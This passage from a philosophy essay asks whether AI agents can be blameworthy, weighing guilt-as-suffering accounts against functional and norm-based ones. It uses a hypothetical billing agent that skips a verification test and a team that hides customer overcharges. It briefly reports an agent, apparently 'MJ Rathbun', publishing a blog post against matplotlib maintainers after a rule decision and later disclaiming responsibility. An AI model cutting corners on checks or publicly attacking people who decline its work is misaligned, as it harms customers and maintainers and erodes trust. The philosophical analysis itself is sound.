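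Daniel Tigard, following the philosopher David Shoemaker, divides responsibility into three kinds. An act is attributable to an agent if it reflects the agent's character. The agent is answerable for the act if it reflects the agent's judgement about reasons, and accountable for it if it reflects the agent's regard for others. A machine might be responsible in only some of these ways. If the billing agent regularly puts speed before checking, it could truthfully say that the skipped test reflected its priorities. It could also show too little regard for the customers only if it is capable of regard for others.

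In *Blameworthy but Unblamable*, Shoemaker (2019) describes a related split in corporations. On this account, a corporation has the features needed to produce blameworthy actions but lacks the capacities needed to be a target of angry blame. Shoemaker calls this a paradox and thinks we can dissolve it only by accepting that there is more than one kind of responsibility.

### Must guilt hurt?

In *Blameworthiness as Deserved Guilt*, Carlsson argues that being blameworthy can't simply mean deserving a reproach. He describes two men, John and Paul, who have committed equally serious crimes and have no excuse. John is prone to guilt and would be tormented by a reproach, while Paul would not be bothered by it. If being blameworthy only meant deserving a reproach, both men would get what they deserved from the same scolding, although only John would suffer from it. Carlsson concludes that to be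 blameworthy is to deserve to feel guilt, and that John and Paul deserve the same amount. Guilt is painful by its nature, so a painless state would not be guilt.

Carlsson uses this account to explain why people are blameworthy only for what they can control, and doesn't apply it to machines. But with one more claim about desert and one about machines, it yields an argument against them:

1. To be blameworthy is to deserve to feel guilt.
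2. To feel guilt is to suffer.
3. Nothing that is incapable of suffering can deserve to suffer.
4. The machine is incapable of suffering.
5. The machine therefore can't be blameworthy.

Amy Sepinwall of the Wharton School applies similar reasoning to companies. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Amy Sepinwall on Blame Emotion and the Corporation* summarises her argument that corporations cannot be blamed, because only those who experience guilt can be blamed, and guilt requires feelings, which corporations lack. Sepinwall insists that this does not make it acceptable for corporations to do wrong.

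The added claim about desert needs some revision. Paul shows that one can deserve guilt without feeling it. The dead are a harder case because they can't feel anything. Fazeli (2026) argues in *The Boundaries of Blameworthiness* that a person's blameworthiness shrinks as they receive the moral harm they deserve, and that this can happen long after their death. If the dead can still be blameworthy, and blameworthiness is deserved guilt, then the dead can deserve guilt. But the dead could once suffer. One can therefore weaken the claim to say that only something that has at some time been able to suffer can deserve to suffer, which still excludes a machine that has never felt anything.

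Carlsson's account also gives some support to the weaker claim. Carlsson holds that if a wrongdoer deserves guilt and doesn't feel it, other people have some reason to make the wrongdoer feel it. If an unfeeling machine could deserve guilt, its developers would therefore have some reason to give it the ability to suffer, so that it could feel the guilt it deserved. That conclusion is hard to believe. One can avoid it by denying that such a machine deserves guilt, or by giving up the idea that to be blameworthy is to deserve pain.

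In *Blame, deserved guilt, and harms to standing*, Björnsson (2022) argues that a wrongdoer can take a fault seriously without suffering. In his main example, Jiro has been so absorbed in his writing that he has knowingly ignored a promise to visit Joan, a friend in crisis. When she rings, he sees at once that he has cared too little about her. He apologises and hurries over, horrified at what he did but relieved to be rid of his old priorities. Björnsson thinks that Jiro is to blame and doesn't suffer, yet nothing is missing from his response. A cheerful promise to do better, by contrast, would not be serious enough.

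On Björnsson's own account, someone is blameworthy for a bad outcome if their falling short of a justifiable standard for how they respond to things explains it in the normal way. Moral standards require us to care enough about other people and their interests. Caring about something, in his sense, means being disposed to notice what helps or threatens it and to use resources to promote it. A wrongdoer has given someone's interests too little weight and has to give them more. Making this correction usually hurts, because it means giving up something else the wrongdoer cares about, but it doesn't have to hurt.

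A program might fit this description. The billing agent could be disposed to notice threats to customers' money and spend ten minutes guarding against them, and that disposition could be too weak. However, Björnsson is writing about people, and Jiro does feel regret, horror and concern. The example counts against the claim that anyone who is blameworthy must deserve to suffer, but it doesn't show that a being with no feelings could be blameworthy.

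Portmore, in *Deserving to Suffer*, would probably find even Jiro's response incomplete. He argues that wrongdoers owe guilt to the people they have wronged, because without it they can't hold themselves accountable, show those people proper regard or appreciate what they did. By that standard, an agent that refunded every customer and never skipped a test again would still owe those customers guilt if it felt none.

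The claim that the machine cannot suffer is partly empirical. Altehenger and Menges consider it plausible that current and near-future systems have no conscious experience. An agent's statement that it feels terrible is weak evidence against this, since people have written many such statements and a language model is trained to produce similar text.

### Guilt without the pain

A machine that can't suffer might still have a state that otherwise functions as guilt does. The model is again the corporation. As LeBar (2019) explains, Björnsson and the philosopher Kendy Hess set two requirements for full moral agency. The agent must be able to act freely and to recognise and act on moral considerations, and it must be capable of reactive attitudes such as guilt and indignation. The corporation itself must have these attitudes; it isn't enough for its employees to have them. *Corporate Crocodile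 Tears?* (Björnsson and Hess 2017) argues that some corporations can meet the second requirement by having states that function as guilt and indignation do.

In a machine, a state like guilt would have to arise from the agent's own judgment that it had done wrong. It would make the agent attend to the wrong and to whoever suffered from it, accept justified anger, and try to repair the damage and act differently. None of the systems built so far does all of this. Arkin's robot restricts its later attacks but repairs nothing, Mohammadi and Yavari's agents receive a signal from a program that they feel guilty, and OpenAI's model has shown no aversion to the violations it reports.

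An engineer could try to combine the missing parts, and the result would be a better candidate for guilt than any of the three, but Carlsson would still say it isn't guilt. Vaidya (2024), in *Can machines have emotions?*, disputes the general principle behind that answer. He argues that a machine with artificial general intelligence could have emotions, and rejects the common argument that machines can't have emotions because they can't have feelings.

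Antill (2024) argues in *Robots and reactive attitudes* that a sophisticated AI might be an appropriate object of reactive attitudes such as love even if it isn't conscious. Resentment is harder to accommodate than love. Carlsson holds that whenever it is appropriate for others to resent a wrongdoer, it is also appropriate for the wrongdoer to feel guilt. A customer who thinks she rightly resents an unfeeling billing agent must therefore reject either Carlsson's account or the claim that only beings that have been able to suffer can deserve to suffer.

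### When the group's norm is corrupt

An agent that can deserve blame may still not deserve it for breaking a group's norm, as in the earlier example of the team in which nobody mentions double charges to customers. The next table assumes that the agent can be morally blameworthy.

| What the agent does | Blameworthy by the team's norm? | Morally blameworthy? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the customers, because the company owes them money | Yes | No |
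| Keeps quiet, knowing that the customers are losing money | No | Yes |
| Keeps quiet, having only ever worked in teams that do the same | No | Disputed |

The last row resembles an example that Carlsson adapts from the philosopher Gideon Rosen. A Hittite lord beats his slaves in an age when everyone takes slavery for granted, and he could hardly have found out that it is wrong. A slave's resentment seems appropriate, yet many philosophers think it would be unfair to blame the lord for ignorance he couldn't help. Like the lord, an agent that learned its norms by watching its team could follow all of them and be praised for it while doing serious wrong.

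Practice-based views have trouble with the first two rows. Gogoshin acknowledges that praise and blame promote conformity. In a corrupt team, praise and blame would therefore train agents to keep quiet, and the agent that told the customers would seem unreliable. Björnsson's account handles the case more easily because it counts only failures to meet *justifiable* standards.

Allan Gibbard's *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) offers another way to separate the two kinds of verdict. Roughly, an act is morally wrong if it would make sense for the agent to feel guilty about it and for others to be angry. The team's actual anger doesn't settle whether the act was wrong. If the agent told customers about money they were owed, its colleagues may be furious, but their anger isn't warranted and the agent has nothing to feel guilty about.

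Gibbard also changes what it means for a verdict to be true, because he thinks calling a feeling warranted expresses acceptance of norms that permit it rather than describing a fact. An agent that says "I am blameworthy" would then be expressing its acceptance of norms that call for guilt and anger over what it did. This raises the question of whether a machine can accept a norm, which Gibbard distinguishes from being in the grip of one. He discusses Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which people kept giving what they believed were painful electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. They may have accepted a norm against hurting people while norms of cooperation and obedience controlled what they did. For the billing agent, one would have to compare the norms it defends in open discussion with those it follows when a colleague gives it an order.

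In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Joel Leibo and colleagues (2024) base norms on sanctions, so that a group has a norm if its members conventionally encourage a behaviour or discourage the alternative. In their theory, what is appropriate depends on the group and the situation, and may be quite arbitrary. People mostly follow such norms automatically, in effect asking what someone like them does in that situation.

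On this theory, a machine's verdict on itself can be true in one sense even if the machine has no feelings or free will. "My act was inappropriate here" is true if members of the group conventionally discourage acts of that kind. Some blame can still be undeserved. If a tired colleague reproaches an agent for a fault that no test could have caught, the colleague isn't applying any convention of the team, so the reproach doesn't make the agent's act inappropriate.

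The theory can't provide a reason to think that the convention itself is wrong. An agent can appeal from a small group to a larger one, since customers and regulators have conventions too and would sanction the team for its silence. But the Hittite lord's whole society accepted slavery, so if appropriateness were the only standard, nobody there could have been correct in saying that beating slaves was wrong. Smith meant his impartial spectator to allow appeals against a whole society's judgment, though society shapes that spectator too.

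### What the agent should conclude

An agent that has told the customers about the double charges can report both that it deserves reproach by the team's norm and that, in its own judgement, it did nothing wrong. It contradicts itself only if it calls itself both blameworthy and not blameworthy without saying which standard it means in each case.

Letting an agent overrule a group's norm is risky, though, because the agent can be sincerely mistaken about which norms are corrupt. MJ Rathbun, for example, saw only prejudice in a decision that followed matplotlib's rule on human involvement. Before concluding that a norm is corrupt, an agent should at least find out what the norm is for and who would be harmed by breaking it. A norm of hiding overcharges from the people who pay them looks corrupt by both tests, whereas matplotlib's rule does not. Even a corrupt norm doesn't justify every way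 of fighting it, and an agent could usually begin by raising its objection with its supervisor.

The agent still has to allow for the possibility that nothing like it can deserve blame. Suppose it skipped the test to save time. It is 0.3 confident that machines like it can be blameworthy, and 0.9 confident that, if they can, it is blameworthy for skipping the test. The probability that "I am blameworthy" is true is then 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. Another agent would reach the same number if it were 0.9 confident that machines can deserve blame but only 0.3 confident that it had no good excuse. A team that saw only the final number couldn't tell whether an agent probably had a good excuse or only doubted that any machine can deserve blame.

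The agent would do better to report the conditional judgement separately: "If I can deserve blame at all, I deserve it for this." That statement can be true or false whatever philosophers decide about machines, and the agent can get it wrong by misremembering what it knew or giving an excuse too much weight. Reporting it separately also stops doubt about whether machines can deserve blame from serving as an excuse for a particular act. Rathbun later argued that it could only operate within its given parameters. If that argument worked, it would have excused the blog post and every line of code equally.
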